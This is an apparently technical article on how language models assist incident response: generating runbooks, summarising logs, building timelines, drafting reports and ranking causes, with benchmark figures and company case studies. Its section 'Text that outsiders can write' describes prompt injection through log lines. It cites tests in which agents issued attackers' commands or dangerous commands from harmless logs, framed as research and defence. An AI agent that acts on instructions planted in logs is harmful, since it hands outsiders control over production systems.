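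| 4. Drop the slot | The owner of the retired copy confirms that nobody needs it | `SELECT pg_drop_replication_slot('<slot_name>');` | Disk use falls within 15 minutes | Disk still over 90% after 15 minutes: call the owner | None; if someone needs the copy after all, they must rebuild it |

The first three steps are read-only, and the only change is made after a named person has confirmed it. The new version also escalates more readily than the draft did. The engineer frees disk space in one situation and in all others goes to someone who knows the database, which is reasonable when the alternative is guessing which files to delete with `rm`.

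### Tests of generated playbooks

Most experiments on generated procedures use Ansible, a tool that carries out a written list of tasks, called a playbook, on many machines. Researchers can run a playbook and count what works. In *KubePlaybook*, Sarda, Namrud and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write playbooks and tested them on two sample applications. They adjusted the first ten prompts by hand until the results were right, then used the same pattern for 120 more. The playbooks scored 98.9% on routine Kubernetes commands and 92.4% on 24 faults. The same team reported functional correctness of 95.5% in *Leveraging Large Language Models for the Auto-remediation of Microservice Applications* (2024).

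The *KubePlaybook* score is the average share of tasks in a playbook that ran correctly. A playbook with nine of ten tasks right scores 90%, even if the tenth empties the wrong disk. In the draft above, five of the six steps would run without an error on a replica, for a score of 83%. Correcting the `du` option would raise the score to 100% but leave the dangerous error in place. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such work shows the scripts are correct, but not that they are safe in production.

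Success rates were much lower in a harder test, *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). *MicroRemed* caused faults in three running test systems and told nine models which component had failed and how. Each model had to choose a repair and write the playbook, which the benchmark then ran. The best model repaired 30% of the faults in one attempt, and 39% when it could query the system first and retry once. Much of the gap from 92% is probably because the prompts in *KubePlaybook* specified the action as well as the target, so GPT-4 was mostly translating an engineer's decision into Ansible's format. This suggests that teams will get better runbooks if they specify the repair instead of asking the model to choose it.

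The models in *MicroRemed* date from 2025, and today's would very likely do better. But a higher score still wouldn't show what else a playbook did, because the benchmark checks only the fault it introduced. If it overloaded one service's processor, for example, it afterwards measures only that service's processor use, so a playbook that cut the load by turning customers away could count as a repair. This gap matters more because newer work such as *E2E-REME* (2026) aims to generate and execute repair plans automatically. A test of production safety would also run each playbook on a healthy system, on the wrong server and on next year's version, and count what it broke.

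## Summarising logs and alerts

When no runbook fits a fault, the on-call engineer usually turns to the logs, where programs record what they are doing. A busy service can write millions of lines an hour, nearly all of them about normal work. A language model can summarise these in a paragraph that takes a minute to read. The summary's value depends heavily on which lines the model received.

The whole log is too long to paste into a model. Models process text as tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and accept only a limited number at once. Two million lines of 40 tokens each make 80 million tokens, far more than the models in the tests below could accept.

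Even much smaller logs give poor results when models are given the whole log. In *LogDx-CI*, Oin (2026) gave three models the logs of 35 failed software builds and scored their explanations out of 1. With the whole log, which averaged about 275,000 tokens, the models had a mean score of 0.35 and each case cost 39 cents. With about 20,000 tokens selected by a simple program, they scored 0.67 and each case cost 3 cents. The program kept the lines around words that signal failure, or just the last 200 lines if that selection was still too long. Production logs are probably harder to cut down. A build tends to stop soon after it fails, so the end of its log is informative, whereas the cause of an outage may come an hour before the errors.

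### From log lines to a short list

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, reports that most systems that summarise logs organise the lines before generating text. The first step is to choose the time window and the services to include. The window should begin well before the first symptom so that it includes any change that triggered the problem.

The alert can help to select the relevant log lines. *LogPilot* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, in which a model reads the rule that triggered an alert and writes a small program to find the matching log lines. The system then collects all the log entries for the failed requests from every service they passed through. In a check of 60 alerts, these programs scored 0.98 out of 1 for quality, but only 0.73 when the model couldn't see the results of its first attempt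 and correct it.

Next, ordinary code removes secrets and personal data before any line reaches the model. It should give each customer a single placeholder, such as `user-17`, so that a reader can still follow that customer through the log. If the filter crashes, the process should stop rather than pass on unfiltered text. Filters that look for known formats will catch most API keys but may miss a password that someone typed into the username box. Oin ran filters for web addresses, access tokens and keys, but they found nothing to remove in the 35 public logs, so the benchmark doesn't show how well they work. A team can test its own filter by planting fake secrets in a test log.

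The code then groups the remaining lines into templates, which are log lines with blanks in place of the parts that vary. For example, "payment 8172 timed out after 5004 ms" and "payment 9021 timed out after 5001 ms" both become `payment <id> timed out after <n> ms`. Jiang and colleagues do this with Drain, an established algorithm that needs no language model. For each template, the code records the number of lines, the first and last times, and the servers involved. It should also keep the most common and rarest values for each blank, because the template may hide an important number.

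The model receives the list of templates with their counts, plus the full text of every rare line. A team might define "rare" as fewer than ten occurrences, and add any template that didn't appear in the same hour the day before. Raw counts are a poor guide to importance. When LogPilot compares failed requests to see which belong together, it replaces each count *v* with log(1 + *v*). A line that appears 1,000 times then has five times the weight of one that appears three times (6.91 versus 1.39), instead of 333 times.

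Finally, the model must link every claim in its summary to the source lines, and ordinary code checks that those lines exist.

### A cause that appears three times

Suppose payments start to fail at 14:03. The team collects two million lines of payment service logs, covering 13:45 to 14:30, and the code reduces them to 180 templates. The figures in this example are invented.

| Template | Level | Lines |
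|---|---|---|
| `request <id> received` | Info | 725,000 |
| `payment <id> accepted` | Info | 425,000 |
| `payment <id> timed out after <n> ms` | Error | 300,000 |
| `no free database connection after <n> ms` | Error | 290,000 |
| `retrying payment <id>, attempt <n>` | Warning | 240,000 |
| 174 other templates | Mixed | 19,997 |
| `connection limit reloaded: <n> to <n>` | Info | 3 |

The last template is the cause. At 14:02, each of the three payment servers loaded a new configuration that cut its limit on database connections from 200 to 20. If the model sees only the commonest templates, it might write this:

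> From 14:03, the payment service ran out of database connections (290,000 lines, first at line 412,950). About 300,000 payment requests timed out, and the service's 240,000 retries added to the load.

With the rare lines as well, it could write this:

> At 14:02, three payment servers each reduced their database connection limit from 200 to 20 (lines 409,112, 409,118 and 409,305). From 14:03, they ran out of connections (290,000 log lines, the first at line 412,950), and about 300,000 payment requests timed out. The logs do not record who changed the limit.

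Everything in the first summary is true, and a reviewer can confirm this by following its link, but it would lead the engineer to look for a traffic surge or a slow database. Reviewers can use links to source lines to catch claims that the model invented, but not omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. This makes omission the more serious error in a summary. An engineer who already suspected the connection limit would notice the omission, but she would hardly need the summary.

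Several common ways of shortening a log would have lost the three lines. A filter that keeps only warnings and errors removes them, because the servers logged the change as routine information. A random sample of 1% of the lines has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of including at least one of them. A window that starts with the first timeout misses them by a minute.

Passing the rare lines to the model costs little. If 40 of the 180 templates are rare and account for 150 lines, the model reads 330 lines, or about 13,000 tokens. At the prices in Oin's test, that costs about 2 cents. Reading all two million lines would cost about $114, even if a model could do it.

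The model may still leave out a line it received. Ordinary code can help here too, by listing under each summary the templates that the summary doesn't cite, with rare and new ones first. Under the first summary above, the change to the connection limit would appear near the top of that list. The engineer would then know about the change, though she would still have to check whether it caused the timeouts.

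### Google's AI Alert

AI Alert, the Google system that investigates an alert before a person sees it, applies the same approach to more than logs. It has a limit of about two minutes because, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues note, any delay to mitigation is harmful. To meet that limit, it queries its sources in parallel, including records of similar past incidents. It can suggest a cause, but its main purpose is to give the engineer facts she can verify through links to the source data. The original alert stays in place, so a poor summary wastes some of the engineer's time but doesn't hide the alert.

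Google gives no figures for how often AI Alert's findings are wrong or leave out something important. As in the payment example, AI Alert's links let an engineer check a release it mentions but don't help them notice one it missed.

### What the tests found

In Oin's build logs, too little text was more dangerous than too much. When one tool compressed each log to about 800 tokens, the models were confidently wrong in 13% of cases. With the whole log, they were never confidently wrong, partly because they often gave no diagnosis when the input was too long. A short extract gives a model no sign that anything is missing. When Oin let a model search the original log as well, the score with the over-compressed extract rose from 0.25 to 0.69. A summariser should therefore be able to search the full logs, preferably in a separate copy.

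*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested the whole task of turning a large log into an incident summary. It used 90 artificial logs, averaging 56,000 lines, generated from published reports of real outages. Fourteen models analysed the logs using Python. Two models, one of them among the fourteen, then scored each summary against a reference, with 0.75 meaning a good match. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.73. Each incident cost $1.56 and took about seven minutes. A setting that made the model reason for longer raised the cost to $2.19 and the time to nine and a half minutes without improving the score.

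The best models scored close to full marks on the overall chain of failure, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on how the incident developed and on the evidence for their claims. Iakovlev and colleagues examined the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest evidence and found that the main faults were omitted or misread critical lines. Newer models would probably score higher, but real logs are likely to be harder, because the artificial ones cover only the parts of a system that were involved in the failure. The judges never saw the logs, so a mistake in a reference summary would have counted against a model that was right.

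Seven minutes is a long time in an outage, and some of it is avoidable. Iakovlev and colleagues examined ten runs and found that 21% of the model's calculations were routine, such as counting lines per minute, and could have been done by ordinary code before the model started.

LogPilot does more of this preparation and is much faster, taking 59 seconds and costing 7.4 cents per alert. It groups failed requests that left similar log lines and gives the model one typical request from each group, which reduces an average of 199 requests to between two and three. On 202 real alerts, it identified exactly the right faulty components in 71% to 80% of cases, depending on the service. The range was 34% to 40% for a model given a sample of the log lines, and 42% to 51% for another system given only warnings and errors. These systems also differed from LogPilot in other ways, so the choice of lines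 does not explain the whole gap.

Jiang and colleagues report that 60.5% of LogPilot's diagnoses in production were completely correct and 23.7% were partly correct, which they combine into an acceptance rate of 84%. The partly correct diagnoses, which identified some causes and missed others, may be the most misleading, since an engineer who confirms one cause has little reason to look for another. The sample may also be small. LogPilot had analysed over 3,500 alerts, but the paper doesn't give the number of diagnoses that engineers rated, and the percentages would fit a sample of just 38 (23 correct, 9 partly correct and 6 wrong).

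LogPilot also found that some requests returned an error to the customer while every service involved logged only routine messages, a problem no summariser can solve. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning can't recover information nobody recorded, so a system should ask for another measurement or report that the evidence is inconclusive. Google partly fills such gaps with Detectr, which groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into reports of possible outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the responsible teams first learned of some outages this way.

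### Models and cheaper detectors

Summarising an incident is a different task from anomaly detection, which means checking every log line for signs of trouble. Language models are an expensive way to detect anomalies. On public logs from supercomputers, *FAME* (2026) found that checking each line with a language model cost between $837 and $1,675 per run, even with the cheaper models. The models caught every anomaly, but apparently by flagging most of the lines. *FAME*'s own detector, a small program trained for the task, cost $10.23, including seven hours of training. It used a large model only once, for 5 cents, to group the types of log line.

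Speed is just as much of an obstacle. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) measured 0.89 seconds and 0.84 cents per prediction for GPT-4, and 0.3 milliseconds for a traditional detector. Processing two million lines one after another would take GPT-4 about 20 days and cost $16,800, while the detector would take ten minutes. GPT-4 is now an old model, and running many requests at once would save time, but the gap is very large. The language model did better on systems with few labelled examples. With 1% of the labels, it scored 89% on a measure that combines missed anomalies and false alarms, compared with 71% for the traditional detector.

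A team can get some of this benefit by having a model write the detection rules once and then running them as ordinary code. In *CodeAD* (2025), this cost about 7 cents per rule and $3.99 in total. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend using specialised detectors for constant monitoring, and language models for interpreting alerts and linking them to changes and runbooks. LogPilot costs 7.4 cents, which is affordable because it runs only after an alert fires.

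### Text that outsiders can write

Outsiders can get text into a log through a web form, the web address they request, or an error message that repeats their input. An attacker can use any of these for prompt injection, and so influence a summary without logging in.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases can reliably keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should instead limit the damage it can do.

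Summaries seem particularly vulnerable to injected text. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added such text to artificial security logs and found that summarising was easier to manipulate than classifying events or recommending a response. The manipulated summaries usually left out the attack or played it down and seldom contained an explicit false label, so a check for false statements would have missed most of them. Simple defences reduced the attacks' average success rate across the three tasks from 27% to 12%. The test used one small, older model, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

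The consequences are worse if the model can also run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and could propose real changes, which the test intercepted. The models issued the attacker's command in between 0% and 86% of trials. Telling them not to make any fixes brought most of them close to zero, but one still issued the command in 30% of trials. Commercial filters missed almost all of the injected text. One model issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent that takes log text as instructions is unsafe even without an attacker. The problem extends beyond logs. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reported a warning from the security firm Tenet that fake reports can trick agents that have trusted access.

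The team should mark log text clearly as data in the model's input and keep a record of which fields outsiders can write to. This makes manipulation harder, but giving the summariser no power to act is a more reliable defence. It needs no credentials for changing systems and no means of sending messages or data outside the company. Shah points out that an agent that can only read can't be manipulated into making changes, whatever the log contains. David C endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For a public website's logs, that person may be an anonymous visitor, who has no right to restart a server.

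A summariser that can't take any actions can still mislead the engineer who reads its summaries. The list of templates and counts helps here too, because ordinary code produces it and an instruction hidden in a log line can't make that code leave something out. Alerts should reach the on-call engineer whether or not the summary mentions them.

The same limits have to cover any program that uses the summary. AI Alert is read-only, but its findings can also go to AI Operator, the Google system that carries out mitigations. In a design like this, an outsider's text could pass through a read-only summariser to an agent that can act on it. The second agent should therefore treat the summary as untrusted, like the logs behind it, and check each fact against monitoring data that outsiders can't write to before it proposes a change.

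## Structuring incident notes and drafting reports

Logs record what programs did, but seldom what the engineers saw, tried and believed. In the payment outage above, the logs show that three servers cut their limit on database connections, but not who noticed or how. That information is scattered across chat messages, command histories and people's memories, and collecting it is slow. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations staff, one participant complained about the time analysts spend filling in report templates and writing summaries. Some teams had tried using language models for this.

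### From messages to a timeline

Suppose the team has six records of the payment outage, all invented. Local time is one hour ahead of UTC, the international standard.

| Record | Origin | Time as recorded | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring | 13:05 UTC | Payment timeouts above 2% |
| 2 | Chat, Ana | 14:07 | "All payments failing, database is slow again" |
| 3 | Chat, Chen (database team) | 14:11 | "Database looks normal, queries are fast" |
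| 4 | Command history, Ben | 14:16 | `restart pay-2` |
| 5 | Command history, Ana | 14:24 | `set-limit payments 200` |
| 6 | Monitoring | 13:21 UTC | Payment timeouts back to normal |

The model starts by extracting events. One message can contain several. In hers, Ana said that payments were failing and guessed that the database was slow. The model also has to tell plans from actions, because "I'll restart pay-2" doesn't show that anyone restarted it. Even a command history shows only that somebody ran a command, not that it worked.

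Ordinary code then puts every event on the same clock. It adds an hour to the monitoring times and subtracts four minutes from the command history, which comes from a machine whose clock runs fast. The team knows the size of that error because pay-2's own log records the restart at 14:12. Zhao and colleagues list clock differences among the reasons evidence from distributed services fails to line up. Here, four minutes are enough to reverse the conclusion. On the uncorrected times, Ben's restart is the last action before the recovery at 14:21, and Ana's change comes three minutes after the recovery. On the corrected times, Ana's change comes one minute before it.

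The model should also cite the source of each entry by record number only, and code should copy the time and wording from that record. The model should then mark each entry as observed or inferred. Zhao and colleagues recommend tying each observed fact to a source and a time interval, and stating how uncertain each inference is.

| Time | Entry | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Payment timeouts rise above 2% | Observed | 1 |
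| 14:07 | Ana sees payments failing | Observed | 2 |
| 14:07 | Ana suspects a slow database | Inferred; conflicts with record 3 | 2 |
| 14:11 | Chen sees fast queries | Observed; conflicts with Ana's suspicion | 3 |
| 14:12 | Ben restarts pay-2 | Observed | 4, clock corrected |
| 14:20 | Ana sets the connection limit to 200 | Observed | 5, clock corrected |
| 14:21 | Payment timeouts return to normal | Observed | 6 |
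| 14:21 | Ben's restart ended the outage | **Inferred; wrong.** pay-2 restarted with its limit still at 20 | 4 and 6, before the clock correction |

The team keeps the wrong inference in the record, clearly marked, because people who read an earlier draft may still believe it. The claim that Ana's change ended the outage is also an inference, but it is much better supported, since the logs show the limit falling just before the trouble began.

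A model asked to write a smooth account may well drop either Ana's suspicion or Chen's reply, but both had noticed something real. Payments were waiting for a free connection, so the database looked slow from the payment service even though it was under little load. The contradiction was a clue that the fault lay between the payment service and the database.

Some contradictions in incident notes arise because a later statement corrects an earlier one. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a tool that drafts post-incident reports from Slack messages and incident data. Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024) explain in *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* that the model sometimes relied on an early statement that an incident affected all regions and missed a later one that only customers connected to US West had lost data. A timeline should keep both statements and link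 the first to its correction.

A longer timeline is also more likely to contain an error. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that if each of *n* entries is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole timeline is correct with probability *pⁿ*. Ten entries at 90% each have about a 35% chance of containing no errors, and thirty at 98% have about a 55% chance. The formula is only a rough guide because errors tend to cluster. In their own use of a model at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, an early mistake carried over into later parts of the analysis and produced a "coherent but wrong post-mortem". The fast clock in the example had the same effect on a small scale, so a person should check the timeline before the model drafts anything from it.

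### Handover notes

The next shift reads a handover note to learn what happened, what is still wrong and what remains to be done. An empty section is dangerous because the reader can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the model left something out.

*Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how Microsoft had a model turn a whole shift log into a structured summary. Every output had a valid format, but none contained all the required sections. In the redesigned system, code copies the times, severities and descriptions from the log. The model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in or whether a problem is still active, and ties each one to the entry's ID. If there is nothing to report, code records what it checked and that it found nothing.

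On 15 artificial logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%, then 73%, then 100%. A summary counts as complete if its sections are present and filled, so it can pass even when the model has misjudged something, such as by classing an unresolved problem as resolved.

### IRM-Analyzer

Google's IRM-Analyzer extracts events, actions, tools and the hypotheses engineers considered from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, then arranges them in chronological order, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Google uses the results to improve its runbooks and to train and test its agents with examples of how people solved earlier incidents.

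When the on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, a related feature suggests which mitigations people applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this check only for mitigations, not for every entry in the timeline. At that point the engineer still remembers what she did, but she may be tired and want to close the incident, and accepting a suggestion is the easiest option. In the payment outage, Ben could truthfully confirm that he restarted pay-2, but a careless reader might take this as confirmation that the restart helped.

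Google grades its records as bronze, silver or gold. Programs label the bronze records, human experts verify the gold ones, and programs that Google has calibrated against the gold set produce the silver ones. Google has not published figures for IRM-Analyzer's accuracy or the time it saves.

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) demonstrates another Google tool on a simulated outage. One command builds a timeline, drafts the post-incident report and suggests follow-up work. The model then files that work as bugs and assigns them to engineers. Filing bugs goes beyond drafting, so a person should approve the list first. If the draft has the wrong cause, engineers may spend a week fixing something that wasn't broken.

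### Effects on speed and quality

The best-known figures come from an early trial in which Google (2024) used a model to summarise security incidents. Security staff rated 50 generated summaries 10% higher than 50 human ones, without knowing who wrote them. In a sample of 300, drafting with the model took 51% less time, and incident leads spent 53% less time writing updates for executives. Very short inputs caused the worst failures, because the model made up most of the summary. Google therefore left the writing to people whenever the input was under 200 tokens.

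A later study at the same company, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It used 18 security analysts, 50 real incidents and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old. In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. They mentioned missing details in the generated summary in 35% of comparisons and factual errors in 42%. One generated summary gave an incident's codename as the name of the malware, and another included repair work that nobody had recorded.

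Analysts mentioned factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons. But in 41%, they credited the generated summary with relevant details, many of which the human one lacked. So the generated summaries were about as complete as the human ones but much less accurate. A team could reverse the usual roles by having an engineer write the summary and the model list what she may have left out.

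The analysts then edited generated drafts, which took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds for writing from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both times include reading about an unfamiliar incident. Someone who had handled the incident wouldn't need to do that, so their proportional saving could be larger. However, the summaries were only about two sentences long, so these times are a poor guide to the saving on a report of several pages.

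Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons. The model may not account for all of this advantage, because the people who wrote the originals were probably busier. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch during the experiment, but the judges didn't see those. The result also depends on careful editing, since 59% of the drafts needed at least one factual correction. Drafts from current models would probably need fewer corrections, but an editor who rarely finds an error may stop looking for them.

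### Statements that leave the company

An internal draft can contain suspicions and contradictions as long as they are marked. A statement to customers, a regulator or a court should include only facts the company has confirmed, and say plainly what the company doesn't yet know. A named person has to check the evidence, approve the exact text and answer questions about it later. Making "the incident team" responsible is not enough, because each member can assume that someone else checked.

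One error that Kramer and colleagues found was a claim, in a generated summary, that the project's owner was working to improve security. The record contained no such claim. A colleague would probably correct the error in an internal note, but in a letter to a regulator it would be a false statement about what the company was doing. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents make a ready-made draft more tempting, but they don't shift responsibility to the software.

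Status updates need the same care because facts change quickly during an outage. If the model repeats the early message about "all regions", unaffected customers may switch to a backup system unnecessarily. Wrongly telling affected customers that they are safe is worse, because they may do nothing. Each update should therefore state when its facts were true.

A team also needs to remove confidential details from a draft before sharing it outside the company. Datadog's tool replaces suspected secrets with placeholders before the text reaches the model, but then puts the original content back into the draft, where readers can see it.

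### Writing as a way to learn

Some practitioners object to generated reports even if the facts are right. In Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), the engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that people often think they understand an outage until they try to explain it in writing and find that their explanation doesn't fit the evidence. If a model writes the report, nobody tests their understanding this way. The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss an important one, and readers who weren't involved will find the account plausible.

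Hochstein considers using a model to draft incident reports more dangerous than using one for code or live diagnosis. Code can fail a test, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't fix the outage, but a wrong report has no obvious test. The model also doesn't talk to the people involved. Similarly, an analyst in the study by Kramer and colleagues said that writing summaries forced them to check that they had followed every lead and that the explanation made sense from start to finish.

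People usually reply that a drafted timeline frees time for this analysis. Hochstein partly agrees, since he doesn't object to using models to gather the material. Datadog's experience also supports dividing the work between models and people. Le and colleagues found that generated drafts reproduced exact events well, while human authors were better at describing the surrounding systems and how to prevent a repeat. The drafts worked best for incidents of low to medium severity.

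The reply is persuasive only if the team spends the saved time on analysis. Neither Datadog nor Google measured whether engineers learned more or less from assisted reports. A manager who sees a finished-looking document may expect the next one sooner. It is safer to have the model draft the timeline and leave the sections on causes and changes blank.

The payment outage shows what those blank sections are for. The reason Ana thought of the connection limit isn't in any of the six records. She may have seen the same fault before or known about that afternoon's configuration change. Someone has to ask her, and her answer could help the next on-call engineer more than anything in the timeline.

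### How a wrong cause comes back

Suppose the team had published the uncorrected report, which listed Ben's restart as the fix. Three months later, payments time out again. An agent searches past incidents, finds the report and suggests a restart. The engineer restarts a server while a colleague repairs the real fault. The new report also lists the restart as the fix. The next search finds two reports listing the same fix, but the second isn't independent evidence because its author was following the first.

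Companies are building systems in which this could happen. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that each report becomes training data. They call this a "virtuous loop", which is accurate if the reports are correct. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that Google's AI Insights continuously reviews past incidents and passes what it extracts to the agents that investigate new ones.

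Research on agents with stored memories describes the same mechanism. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent retrieves a wrong record, it can distort the current task, and storing the result can spread the error to later tasks. Wrong records often get stored even when people inspect the agent's work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an existing error affects behaviour, from reproduction, in which the agent writes the error into a new record. Reproduction is harder to clean up because deleting the original record leaves the copies. These experiments didn't use incident reports, so they don't show how often such errors spread in operations.

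Models can also add wrong causes. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosis from incident reports, a model correctly identified file uploads as the failing feature but attributed the failure to a generic backend problem, when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, saw similar errors when it used models to analyse thousands of its old reports. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes a small model that generated a fictitious incident involving the database DynamoDB because a linked runbook had the name in its title. Larger models rarely fabricated events, but about 10% of the time they still attributed an incident to a technology that the report only mentioned.

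Zalando's staff at first checked every generated summary, and later a random 10% to 20%. Sampling gives a good estimate of the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. If 100 of 1,000 summaries name the wrong cause and reviewers catch every error in a random 20% sample, about 80 wrong summaries remain. That may be acceptable for spotting broad trends, which was Zalando's purpose, but it is much less acceptable if an agent might retrieve any one of them during an outage.

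Each report should therefore give its cause a status (suspected, confirmed or disproved), along with the evidence and the name of the person who confirmed it. A search tool can then show suspected causes as leads and keep disproved ones out of its suggestions. A report that relies on an earlier one should link to it, so readers can see when both rest on the same guess. If someone disproves a cause, the team can follow the links to find and correct every later report and runbook that repeated it.

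## Suggesting causes and fixes before a person decides

During an outage, the on-call engineer has to choose a fix before any cause is confirmed. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at a large cloud provider who saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed a database fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The real cause was in a container, an isolated copy of a program, whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. An AI agent could have investigated both explanations at once, but it could also have made the same mistake.

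### Investigating without changing anything

Zhao and colleagues class six of the 22 systems they audited as read-only investigators, which choose their own queries but leave every change to a person. They recommend that such an agent record competing explanations, with the evidence for and against each, so that the first plausible explanation doesn't determine all its later queries.

Suppose an agent starts work on the payment outage at 14:05, when the log is filling with "no free database connection" errors. It first lists possible explanations and works out what it should see if each one is true. The whole example, including the results, is invented.

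| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The database is slow | Queries take longer inside the database | Query times are normal |
| More customers are paying | New orders rise before the errors start | New orders are steady, and the extra requests are retries |
| A bug keeps connections open after use | Open connections climb slowly to the limit of 200 per server | No climb |
| Someone lowered the connection limit | Open connections stay at a new, lower ceiling | Each server has had exactly 20 since 14:02 |

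The agent then looks for queries whose results would differ between the explanations. Counting the connection errors doesn't help, because all four explanations predict them. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after each result is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the chance of that result if the explanation is true.

Suppose the agent gives the slow database a 40% probability of being the cause and the other three causes 20% each. If the errors are equally likely under all four, finding another 100,000 of them doesn't change these probabilities. Normal query times might be 5% likely if the database is slow and 90% likely otherwise. Observing them would cut the probability of the slow database to about 4% and raise the others to about 32% each. If connections holding steady at 20 are 95% likely under the lowered limit and 2% likely under any other cause,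 observing that as well would raise the probability of the lowered limit to about 96%.

A real agent has only rough guesses for these numbers, and the 96% depends on the true cause being on the list. If it isn't, the agent can become very confident in the least bad of four wrong explanations. The list should therefore include "something else", and the agent should record anything its favoured explanation doesn't account for.

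The agent's own queries can also produce false evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents diagnose faults, describes agents that tried to connect to a service on the wrong port. An agent could then mistake the expected connection failure for a symptom of the outage. Other agents overlooked clues in missing data, such as the absence of logs from a component that had stopped.

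Finally, the agent should stop investigating when one explanation has survived a check that could have disproved it and its rivals have failed theirs. It should also stop when it reaches its limit on time or queries, or when no available query can separate the remaining explanations. In the last two cases, it should report that the evidence is insufficient and name the missing measurement. If nobody had recorded the number of open connections, for example, the agent could ask the engineer to read it directly from one server. Google's AI Operator hands over to a person when it can't identify the cause, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it also posts its whole investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start again.

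An agent with read-only access also can't experiment. The limit fell at 14:02 and the errors began at 14:03, but that order alone doesn't prove that the lower limit caused the errors. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his reliability work at Anthropic, Palcuie says that models are extremely good at reading logs but still struggle to tell causation from correlation. According to daily.dev's summary of the talk, Claude mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity. The two are easy to confuse because servers that lose a cache do more work per request and so look overloaded.

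### The parts of a suggestion

A suggestion should give the engineer what she needs to reject it quickly. For the payment outage, it might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 14:02, a new configuration cut each payment server's limit on database connections from 200 to 20 |
| Evidence | Log lines 409,112, 409,118 and 409,305; graph of open connections per server |
| Rival cause | A slow database, which would also make payments wait. Query times are normal, but the agent has no measurements of the network in between |
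| Next check | Read the current limit on pay-1. If it is 200, the claim is wrong |
| Possible fix | Restore the limit on one server and compare it with the other two. First ask the database team whether anyone lowered the limit on purpose |

The next check takes less than a minute and changes nothing. Trying the possible fix on one server would also test the claim, which the agent couldn't do itself. If timeouts fall on that server and continue on the other two, the claim is very probably right. But this is a production change, so a person decides whether to make it. Knowing the cause isn't enough to decide, because somebody may have lowered the limit to protect a database that was close to failing.

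*STAR* (2026), a method for finding and repairing errors in agents' diagnoses, uses a similar format. Each piece of evidence has an identifier, and the final report ranks the possible causes, with a confidence score for each and the smallest tests that would verify them. The identifiers make corrections easier. If an early piece of evidence came from the wrong time window, everything the agent inferred from it may also be wrong, so the agent has to redo its work from that point rather than just edit the conclusion.

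Whether a suggested fix is ready to run matters less than one might expect. *ARGUS* (2026) tested a diagnosis agent with six on-call engineers at one company and scored the agent's fixes partly on whether someone could run them exactly as written, but the engineers checked every command before running it.

### Google's results

Google's Incident Hypothesis gives the on-call engineer one credible lead on the cause, steps to verify it, and links to the relevant graphs or logs. It draws on monitoring, logs, runbooks and similar past incidents. In an A/B test, Google provided these suggestions for some incidents and not others, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that they cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. This is unusually good evidence for the field because most studies of diagnosis measure only whether an answer is right, not whether users got their service back sooner.

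Google has not published the number of incidents in the test, the margin of error, or how often the hypotheses were wrong. The last omission matters most because an average saving can hide outages that the tool made longer, and a team would want to know which ones. For example, if 60% of hypotheses are right and each shortens the outage by 30%, while the other 40% are wrong and each lengthens it by 20%, the average saving is 0.6 × 30% − 0.4 × 20% = 10%. The average would be the same if every hypothesis saved 10%, but in the first case the tool makes two outages in five last longer.

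Investigation Dashboards have a larger reported effect, cutting mean time to mitigate by roughly 44% for supported incidents. The system builds a page for each incident and runs automated checks in parallel, using more than a hundred troubleshooting programs that product teams wrote. It looks for anomalies, compares them with the alert, and then assesses whether a promising one, such as a recent release, is the cause.

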